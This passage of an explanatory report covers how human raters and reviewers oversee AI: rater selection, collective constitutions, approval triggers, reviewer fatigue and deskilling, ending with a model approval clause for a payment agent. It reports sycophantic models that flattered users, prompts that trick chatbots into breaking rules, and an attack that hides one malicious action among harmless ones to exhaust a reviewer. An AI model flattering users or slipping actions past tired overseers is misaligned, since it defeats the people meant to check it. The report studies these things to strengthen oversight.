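Mixed advice wins, although 60% of raters prefer secular advice to either alternative. That may be a good compromise, since everybody gets their first or second choice. But mixed advice wins only because the options include the religious answer, which is nobody's first choice. If the developer leaves that answer out, secular advice beats mixed by 60 to 40. Whoever generates the options can therefore change the result even if no rater's preferences change, which makes Zhang and colleagues' finding about narrow options more serious.

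Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer religious advice to mixed advice, the average for mixed advice would fall to 40%, and secular advice would win. Contractors rarely know enough about the other raters to try this, but an organised campaign could use the tactic on a public chatbot.

### Quotas, weights and separate models

The simplest remedy is to recruit raters in proportion to the population, or to give more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose low-income students are 20% of all students but only 50 of 1,000 raters. Giving each of them four times the influence they would have without weighting raises the group's influence to 20%. But an estimate of the group's views based on 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the group would still lose the vote on Pell Grants.

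A developer could go further and give extra weight to the opinions of the people an answer affects most. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests this for text that disproportionately affects a minority. Someone then has to decide who is affected and how much more their opinions should count, which can't be settled by any statistical method.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or are judging by different standards. The researchers tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of their model, which judged answers by the low end of the range,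 did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. Using the low end could work against minorities, though, because an answer that a few people love and others dislike also has a wide range.

Separate models, or one model that adapts to each user, could give both the 60% and the 40% what they prefer. The system would have to know which group a user belongs to. Guessing from age or nationality would often fail because people of the same age or nationality disagree so much, so letting users choose is safer. Adapting to each user also makes it easier to flatter them, as the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users did, and doesn't help third parties, such as a person the user wants to harass.

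Adaptation makes audits harder too, since an auditor with a new account won't see what other people see. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes one solution, in which 160 people asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts before the US midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Members of the public can help decide the rules a model should follow instead of rating its answers. In a citizens' assembly, a small group hears evidence and discusses it before deciding. An assembly can settle a general question, such as whether a chatbot should give opinions on abortion, though it can't rate millions of answers. Kirk and colleagues note that people may reach different conclusions in a group than when researchers ask them one at a time.

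Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something between an assembly and a poll. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that an AI uses to choose between answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults proposed principles and voted on each other's. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, which left 275 statements.

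To protect minorities, they didn't simply select the statements with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

Group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. If 98% of the first group and 60% of the second support a statement, it has about 85% support overall but scores 0.59 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

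About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, but human raters found the other model slightly more harmless.

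On political questions, the public model's answers were less like Americans' opinions, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model refused to give an opinion more often, which may be what participants wanted. People can want an impartial chatbot without wanting one that repeats their own views, so a developer has to decide whether to represent people's opinions or their preferences about how a chatbot should behave.

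*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this by giving the smaller of two broad groups a near-veto, but it doesn't specially protect a small minority spread across both groups. The researchers also excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, and their recruiter couldn't balance the sample by race. Because divisive statements failed, the constitution gives the least guidance on divisive questions, where people most need a fair procedure.

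The study also did not measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this was still untested. Principles can conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve those conflicts.

### Public opinion and expert knowledge

Some questions don't call for a representative sample of raters. A pharmacist is much more likely than a random member of the public to know whether two drugs are safe together. If 60% of raters believe a false answer, their ratings will train the model to give it, even if the sample is representative.

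PRISM's participants seem to recognise this difference. They largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether it should reflect their values, which received an average rating of 54.

Many questions need both kinds of judgement. Suppose a patient asks about an operation that leaves one person in 200 with lasting pain. A surgeon can check the figure and say what increases the risk. Former patients can better judge whether an answer that mentions the risk only in its last line is misleading. A developer could have doctors reject the inaccurate answers, then let patients choose among the rest. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) similarly proposes combining the public's will with expert judgement.

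### Users who volunteer their ratings

Users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are neither a representative sample nor a panel of experts. Suppose a chatbot has 100 heavy users, who each read 300 answers a month, and 900 light users, who each read 10. If everyone rates 5% of the answers they read, the heavy users supply 1,500 ratings and the light users 450, so a tenth of the users account for 77% of the ratings. People with strong feelings may also rate more often.

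Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between models' answers. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM. Both the raters and the prompts differed, with Arena's visitors asking more about coding and practical tasks, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference contributed. Still, it shows that a ranking from volunteers may not apply to other people with other questions.

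Recruiting more people doesn't automatically solve this. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a study that used quotas for age, ethnicity and political affiliation and had 23,404 participants, over fifteen times as many as PRISM. That allows much finer comparisons between groups, but all the participants came from Prolific and lived in the UK or the US.

The people an AI system affects most may never get to rate it. An insurer could train claims software on ratings from its own doctors, or a bank could use ratings from its loan officers. Either could truthfully say that its system learns from human feedback, even if no patient or borrower gave any.

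## Comparing the cases: when to ask, whom to ask and what it costs

Besides finding the right people, the designers of an engagement requirement have to decide when the system asks, what the person sees and what happens if they don't answer. The eight cases differ on all three.

| Case | Trigger | Reviewer | Information shown | If nobody answers | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman's proposal | Action: anything consequential | A human who must understand the decision | The AI's explanation, perhaps with a quiz | The action waits | None, since it is only a proposal |
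| Train alerters | Clock: time without input | The driver | A light and a sound | The train brakes | No success rate; drivers answered alarms before two Australian collisions |
| EU AI Act | Left to the provider and deployer | A trained overseer at the deployer | Enough to interpret the output | Not specified | None yet; the first high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Utah prescribing | Stage: every case at first, later a sample | Doctors, including the company's own | The patient's answers and prescription records | The prescription waits at first, but later goes ahead | Doctors agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals |
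| Coding agents | Action: commands and edits | The user | Often only the command | The agent waits | Testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |
| Insurance denials | Action: every denial on medical grounds | The insurer's doctor | The patient's file, if the doctor opens it | The denial needs a signature | 1.2 seconds per denial on average, which Cigna disputes |
| GPT-4o update | The user's choice to rate an answer | Users | One answer, before its consequences | Training uses the ratings that arrive | A more sycophantic model, withdrawn within days |
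| Rater studies | The researcher's request | Paid participants | Usually two to four answers | Missing views don't count | Model rankings changed with the raters |

Only the coding study showed people known dangers and counted how many they stopped. Utah's 91% is an agreement rate and Cigna's 1.2 seconds is a review time, so neither measures how many mistakes the doctors caught. The figures can't be used to rank the eight arrangements, but other research helps with the choices their designers had to make.

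### By the clock or by risk

Asking for human review when the risk is high finds dangerous actions better than asking at set times, though timed check-ins can test whether anyone is there. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software first scored the risk. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that software scoring cut reading work by 44%, while radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse.

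The software also advised the radiologists, so the way it divided their work may explain only part of the improvement. At least one person still read every image, which is much more cautious than letting an agent take low-risk actions without review.

Many systems are too fast even for that. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) argues that human approval of each step often defeats the purpose of using AI. It suggests that people set limits on what the system may do and revise them at their own pace. A detector would watch for changes in behaviour and could stop the system until someone reviews it. For example, if an agent that usually pays 40 familiar accounts a day tried to pay 15 new ones in a morning, the detector would stop it even if each payment was small.

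A detector like this can miss a single well-disguised fraud or break without anyone noticing, which is a reason to keep an occasional scheduled check even where the system mostly uses risk to decide when to ask a human.

### One action or the whole plan

A person who approves a plan answers one question instead of forty, and seems to take it more seriously. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only about 3% of permission prompts. A plan can also be easier to correct than a finished proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. A user can confirm an action, or take back control to change its details or add information. With the second kind, the woman with the plumber's bill could correct the account number herself instead of refusing the payment and hoping the agent finds the mistake.

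But while it works, an agent may come across something nobody considered when approving the plan, such as an email in the inbox containing a fraudster's instructions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore want software to check the agent's authority each time it calls an outside tool. They argue that even if the agent holds a valid password or token, that doesn't show that the person who set the task agreed to this particular use of it.

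Checking actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Ten payments of £900 can each pass a £1,000 limit and still empty an account. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on combined effects as one of the two main gaps in current systems. A sensible compromise is for a person to approve the plan and its limits, and for software to check each action and keep running totals. The agent then contacts the person again only before departing from the plan or when a total gets too high.

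### The user or someone independent

Only the developer who asked an agent to delete "old experiment files" knows whose files she meant. But she is a worse judge of whether the agent's code is safe for other people, especially if she wants to finish work for the day. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish between reviewers who have the expertise to evaluate the output and reviewers who don't benefit from its approval. An insurer's doctor has the expertise but works for the company that saves money on denials, whereas a patient's neighbour has no stake in the claim but can't read the scan.

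The user's approval is enough for an action that affects only her and that she can judge. If strangers bear the risk, the rule should require someone else's approval, even though that person will need time to learn what the user already knows. Requiring both approvals is safer still if the two people judge separately, but it doubles the work.

### Stopping or carrying on

If the system carries on when nobody answers, a reviewer who is off sick in effect approves every request. Stopping is therefore the better default for most actions that people can't undo, although it can sometimes cause greater losses than carrying on.

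Suppose the woman doesn't answer when the agent asks whether to pay a £480 invoice. If there is a 1% chance that the invoice is fraudulent, the expected loss from paying is £4.80, while waiting incurs a £10 late fee, so the agent should pay. If the account number has changed and the chance of fraud is 50%, the expected loss is £240 and the agent should wait. The default when she doesn't answer should therefore depend on the action, and a rule can set it in advance for each kind of action.

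Medicine is a harder case, because waiting for approval can hurt the patient. A man who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on a Friday may be worse off going without them until he can reach a doctor on Monday than continuing to take the same tablets. A rule could allow a few days' supply until a doctor reviews the request, which would limit the harm from wrongly withholding the tablets or wrongly supplying them.

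### When asking more protects less

If reviewers miss too much, an obvious response is to ask them about more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this can backfire. Turan collected 125 possible actions of a coding agent, mostly hard cases, and judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A guard, which is software that scores each action's risk, either let the action run or escalated it, meaning that it passed the action to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability depended on how many requests had already arrived:

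r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
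|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates everything, and about 35 when it escalates 64% of actions. Escalating less lets some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is less tired and catches a larger share of the rest.

Under the same formula, once requests exceed the reviewer's capacity, each one lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by 0.02, until reliability reaches its floor. If five dangerous actions are still to come, an extra request lets through 0.1 more of them on average. At a reliability of 0.8, the request is worth making only if the action has more than a 12.5% chance of being dangerous (0.1 ÷ 0.8).

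Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the result follows directly from it. The curve also starts too high, since even a fresh reviewer misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's paper were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. When dangerous actions are rarer, harmless requests use up more of the reviewer's attention, so choosing what to ask about probably matters more.

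Turan also had three AI personas act as reviewers and label the 125 actions: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately on what is risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers may agree more or less, but a company that doesn't tell its reviewers how much risk to accept should expect them to differ.

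An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. Asking for approval more selectively delays this attack but doesn't prevent it. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it did no better than the first guard.

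*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before a failure reveals it. A company that waits for an accident before reducing the number of prompts may therefore act too late.

### What real people do with the cases a machine passes on

In research on "learning to defer", computer scientists train a model to decide most cases itself and escalate those that a person would probably judge better. Most of these methods assume that the person's accuracy stays the same whatever the model escalates. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops that assumption and trains the model with reviewers who tire, but those reviewers are simulated.

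Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested real people in *Too Much of the Same*, after first showing that deferral methods tend to pass on an uneven mix of cases. Three methods deferred about a tenth of all chest X-rays but 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung, a condition present in only about 3% of the training images. Deferring these cases may be the right choice for the model, since it has seen few examples of them, but it changes the mix of cases the human sees.

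The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. They also did worse on the other kind of galaxy when it was the more common one.

This is the opposite of what happened in visual searches, where people missed rare tools. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants who had given the same answer many times began to doubt it and switched when they shouldn't have. Their analysis supports this explanation but doesn't settle it. Telling reviewers that the cases may not be evenly split between answers is an easy precaution.

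Accuracy didn't fall over the 150 images, whereas Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have been exhausted by the 65th. But the tasks differ. The researchers chose 150 images partly to avoid fatigue, the best performers earned a bonus, and nobody could finish faster by approving a machine's suggestion. A capacity limit therefore has to come from testing reviewers on the actual job.

### Hours and queues

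Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each. Reviewing all of them would take 8.3 hours without breaks, which is longer than a normal working day. Reviewing a tenth of them would take 50 minutes.

Reviewing just a tenth of the actions is worthwhile only if that tenth includes the dangerous ones. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 actions are dangerous and the reviewer catches 80% of those they see.

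| What the person reviews | Time per day | Dangerous actions caught | Time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 8.3 hours | 4 | 2.1 hours |
| A random tenth | 50 minutes | 0.4 | 2.1 hours |
| A tenth chosen by risk, with 4 of the 5 dangers | 50 minutes | 3.2 | 16 minutes |

Reviewing the other 900 actions would take another 7.5 hours and catch only 0.8 more dangerous actions. If the long day lowered the catch rate to 60%, full review would catch 3, fewer than reviewing only the well-chosen tenth would. But the smaller review's advantage depends on software first finding four of the five dangerous actions.

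The agent also has to wait. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can answer 960 requests at 30 seconds each, so a backlog of 40 builds up every day. Waiting becomes a problem even before that point, because requests come in bunches. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average wait before a review starts is

Wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

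where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. A reviewer who is busy half the time keeps the agent waiting 30 seconds on average. At 90% the wait is 4.5 minutes, and at 95% it is 9.5. An employer that keeps its reviewers fully occupied to save money therefore makes its agents slow, which adds to the pressure to approve quickly.

Better tools can reduce review time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a court should rule against someone who never answered a lawsuit. The assistant, which cited the relevant documents, made reviewers 5.3 percentage points more accurate and cut their time by about 26%. The same percentage cut would reduce the 8.3 hours to about 6.2, which helps much less than choosing what to review.

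### When a person makes a good system worse

Reviewers can also lower the accuracy of a system that is better than they are. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54), according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

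Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor limited to generative AI, with similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers and find that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fall short of whichever does better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples.

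Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier evidence from coding, where people had more to contribute on what an agent should do than on each command it ran.

The experiments may also understate how well human reviewers can perform. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received the AI's explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback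 itself, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, approvers have little chance to improve if they never find out which approvals were mistakes.

Conversation with the AI may help too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. In a second dataset, people received an AI's advice and explanations but couldn't reply. Whenever that AI was wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Most approval prompts resemble this second arrangement. The datasets used different tasks and systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference, but letting a reviewer question the agent seems worth testing.

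A simple inequality shows when a reviewer improves accuracy. If the system is wrong in a share e of decisions, the reviewer corrects a share c of the mistakes and wrongly overrules a share f of the good decisions, review helps if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If the reviewer corrects 60% of the system's errors (c = 60%) and the system is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer can wrongly overrule up to 3.2% of good decisions before accuracy falls below that of the system alone. If the system improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit drops to 0.6%. Few people overrule good decisions that rarely, so a reviewer who used to improve accuracy can start to reduce it after an upgrade.

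But mistakes aren't all equally bad. Turan counts letting a catastrophic action run as 50 times worse than a false alarm. At that weight, the reviewer of the better system could stop up to 30% of good actions and still be worth having. People should therefore stay involved in the few decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic, even when the system is more accurate than they are, and let it act alone on many of the others.

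### Losing the skill to review

The best-known recent evidence that reviewers lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun to use software that marks possible growths during the examination. Before they had the software, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

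A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the fall. Osmani (2025), a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

Other doctors disagreed about what the fall would mean even if it was real. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who rely on software to spot growths may put their effort into other parts of the examination, such as looking behind folds. They thought this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it.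 Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

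Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working unaided. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a serious decline. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is almost as large as the fall in Poland.

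All these doctors still held the camera and searched the bowel themselves, so people who only approve an agent's work could lose their skills faster. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then failed to notice even obvious errors. Spatola urges agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after they have used it for a while.

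### A model clause

A housing association could use an agent that pays its invoices and takes about 1,000 actions a day. The association's rule for the agent might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent must ask before it pays a new or changed account, pays one recipient more than £5,000 in a week, permanently deletes a record or departs from the plan that a manager approved that morning. It must also ask about ten other actions a day, which software outside its control picks at random. |
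| Reviewer | A trained finance officer answers. The officer must not have ordered the goods, and the association may not reward speed. The screen shows the amount, the recipient and the bank's own record of the old and new account numbers. |
| Workload limit | No officer answers more than 60 requests a day. If more arrive, the agent takes no new invoices until a second officer joins or a manager narrows its tasks. |
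| Default | A payment waits until someone answers. After four working hours the request goes to a deputy. If nobody answers any request for a whole working day, all payments stop. |
| Test | Every six months, and after any major update, an outside auditor plants 100 errors among the requests and publishes the catch rate and false alarm rate. If the officers catch fewer than 80, the bank lowers the agent's spending cap until they pass. The agent's developer may not train it on the approvals. |

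The fixed list of actions comes from Schulman's proposal, and the morning plan comes from the coding agents. The weekly total guards against a fraudster who splits one large payment into small ones. Random questions appear in the theorems on asking for help and in Utah's later stages.

Cigna's scorecards are the reason for the rule against rewarding speed. Taking the account numbers from the bank gives the officer facts that don't come from the agent.

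The AI Act sets no maximum workload, so the clause sets a limit of 60 requests a day, which take two hours at two minutes each. The limit is a guess, and the association should lower it if officers miss more planted errors late in the day. The clause's remedy for overload comes from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal checkpoint between an agent and its actions. Under that proposal, when there are too many requests, the agent is given a narrower job or a second approver is added. The agent can't create, suppress or avoid a request.

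Stopping all payments after a day without a reply works like the train alerter. The ten random questions also serve as a check-in, because they ensure there is always something to answer. A script could answer them, much as the horn at Hoxie reset the alerter, but one that approved everything would fail the test because it would also approve the planted errors.

One officer working at the limit would handle about 7,500 requests in six months, so roughly one in 75 would contain a planted error, which is rare enough to resemble ordinary work. The auditor should tell officers about each error afterwards, since feedback seems to help people judge a system. Some test cases should come from complaints by suppliers and tenants, who would otherwise have no say in what counts as a mistake. Officers should also process a batch of invoices without the agent every month, as the colonoscopy letter suggests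 for doctors. The test after an update fills a gap in Doctronic's agreement with Utah, and the ban on training with approvals is a response to the effect users' ratings had on GPT-4o.

With this pass mark, a team that catches 90% of errors on average would almost always pass, but one that catches 80% would often fail. So an association that wants to keep its agent's spending cap has a good reason to give its officers more than the minimum time.
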